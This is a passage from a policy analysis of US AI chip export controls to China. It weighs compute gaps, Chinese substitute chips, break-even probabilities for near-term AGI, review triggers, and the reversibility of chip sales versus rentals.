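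The effect on Chinese models is much less obvious. AI Frontiers found in July 2025 that American and Chinese models were fairly evenly matched on benchmarks, and Luong reported in March 2026 that Chinese laboratories had narrowed the gap with leading Western models. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's success to better use of memory and synthetic data rather than to access to the most advanced chips.

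While AI is improving quickly, even a large compute gap should produce only a small lag. If effective compute grows tenfold a year in both countries, a country with a fifth as much compute but equally good methods reaches each level $\log_{10} 5$, or 0.7, years later, which is about eight months. Copying would shorten the delay. If growth slowed to 3.7-fold a year, as in the earlier case where both compute and algorithms slow down, the same gap would mean a delay of about 15 months. Slower progress can therefore make a compute advantage last longer, if China doesn't use the extra time to close the gap.

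Strong Chinese models do not show that American chips are unnecessary. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If leading Chinese developers trained on banned Blackwell chips, their models are better evidence of weak enforcement than of success without American hardware. Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead, because Anthropic has stopped releasing its newest models.

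#### Replacing American chips

Controls give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, whose revenue pays for better chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a forecast that Chinese suppliers would capture about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Huawei's 950PR chip performs somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them, though one of its large systems uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system.

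It is hard to know how much of this growth the controls caused. China was trying to become self-sufficient in semiconductors before 2022, and Beijing continued to favour domestic chips after Washington allowed H200 sales. Loosening controls now would therefore win back only part of the market. Imposing the controls probably strengthened China's resolve more than keeping them would, so this drawback is a stronger argument against the original decision than against continuing the controls.

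### Choosing without agreeing on a date

Suppose controls bring a benefit $b$ if AGI is near and a net cost $c$ if it isn't. If $p$ is the chance that it is near, controls pay on average when $pb > (1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With $b = 9$ and $c = 1$, the break-even chance is 10%. Someone who gives near-term AGI a 15% chance should then support the same chip controls as someone who gives it 80%, even if their median dates for AGI are decades apart.

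The values of $b$ and $c$ are only illustrative, and the earlier objections change them. If smuggling and copying remove two-thirds of the benefit, $b$ falls from 9 to 3 and the break-even chance rises to 25%. If controls also make a race more dangerous and that harm is 2, $b$ falls to 1 and the break-even chance rises to 50%. If the harm exceeds the remaining benefit, controls do more harm than good however near AGI is. If instead $b$ is still 9 and controls have military value worth 0.5 even if AGI is far away, $c$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and the break-even chance falls to about 5%.

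AGI counts as "near" here only if it arrives while the controls are effective. In the earlier table, the chance of this was close to one-half for chips, so controls are worthwhile if their benefits at least slightly outweigh their drawbacks. With the chance that close to one-half, better evidence about smuggling or the danger of a race is more useful than another revision of the median date for AGI.

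The government can also change the controls as it learns more, so the choice depends on how much of the harm from each mistake it can undo. Let $p$ be the probability that AGI is near, $x$ the loss from keeping controls for now if AGI is far away, and $y$ the loss from loosening them if it is near. Keeping them is better when $p > x/(x+y)$.

| What the government can undo | $x$ | $y$ | Break-even chance |
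|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It can lift controls with little lasting harm, but can't recover chips it let companies sell | 0.2 | 6 | 3% |
| It can stop sales in time, but controls permanently strengthen China's chip industry | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| It can't recover the chips or reverse the growth of China's industry | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Supporters of controls tend to describe the first case and opponents the second. The third seems closest to the truth, though both kinds of damage have limits. Chips lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear. China is already determined to make its own, so another year of controls may add little to its resolve.

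### Triggers for changing course

Sarma and colleagues warn that almost any precaution can be justified by arguing that underpreparing would do far more harm than overpreparing. If the benefit of controls were 999 times the harm they did, even a 0.2% chance that AGI was near would justify them. They point out that overpreparing also does harm, which people tend to underweight because it is spread out and slow to appear. For example, nobody can count the research that a restriction prevented.

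They propose separating policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. For the second kind, they would have governments state the timeline they assume and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. For example, an AI that completed software projects lasting several weeks without human help would call long timelines into question. Sullivan and Feldman similarly want officials to decide which world is most likely, prepare for the most dangerous ones, and know which policies they can reverse.

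Applied to chip controls, triggers might look like this:

| Evidence | What it would suggest | Policy to review |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself | AGI may be near | Licences for older chips, such as the H200 |
| Capability stays flat for a year while companies keep training and releasing larger models | Progress may have levelled off | Limits whose main purpose is to delay AGI |
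| Chinese factories produce competitive AI chips in large numbers | Chip bans have lost much of their effect | Bans on chips that China can match |
| Chinese laboratories match new US models within weeks, using few advanced chips | Copying is easy | The balance between restricting chips and protecting models |

Sarma and colleagues advise against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. People also argue at the time about what each result means. A trigger can still require officials to review a policy by a fixed date and explain why they are keeping it.

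### Measures that suit either timeline

Some measures make sense to both sides of the timeline debate, while others make sense only if AGI arrives soon or China finds it hard to catch up.

| Measure | If AGI is near | If AGI is far away | Holds up under both views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI and tracking China's compute | Gives warning | Shows when to loosen controls | Yes |
| Protecting unreleased models from theft | Prevents an immediate loss of the lead | Still useful while copying is hard | Mostly |
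| Expanding US research, talent and power supply | Helps somewhat | Helps for decades | Yes |
| Controlling chipmaking equipment | Existing controls help, new ones may be too late | Slows Chinese production for years | Mostly |
| Enforcing existing chip rules | Closes a large leak | Useful as long as any limits remain | Mostly |
| Banning sales of the newest chips to China | Strongest case | Depends on China's own chips and on military uses | No |
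| Banning sales of older chips to China | Helps if they add much to China's supply | Encourages replacement for less benefit | No |
| Restricting chips for many other countries | Limits the number of competitors | Costs sales and influence | No |

Equipment controls work relatively well because few countries can supply the machines. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment. The controls therefore depend on allies continuing to agree for many years, and China is investing heavily in replacements.

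Renting chips to Chinese companies is easier to reverse than selling to them. If the US government becomes convinced that AGI is near, it can press a data centre operator in Malaysia to cut off a Chinese customer, but it can't recover a chip already sold to a company in Shenzhen. By this standard, the government should have been more willing to let Chinese companies rent chips than buy them. In 2026 it moved partly the other way, easing H200 sales to China in January and restricting large rentals in November. Renting has its own risks, because the operator may not know what its customer is doing, and the customer keeps any model it has already trained.
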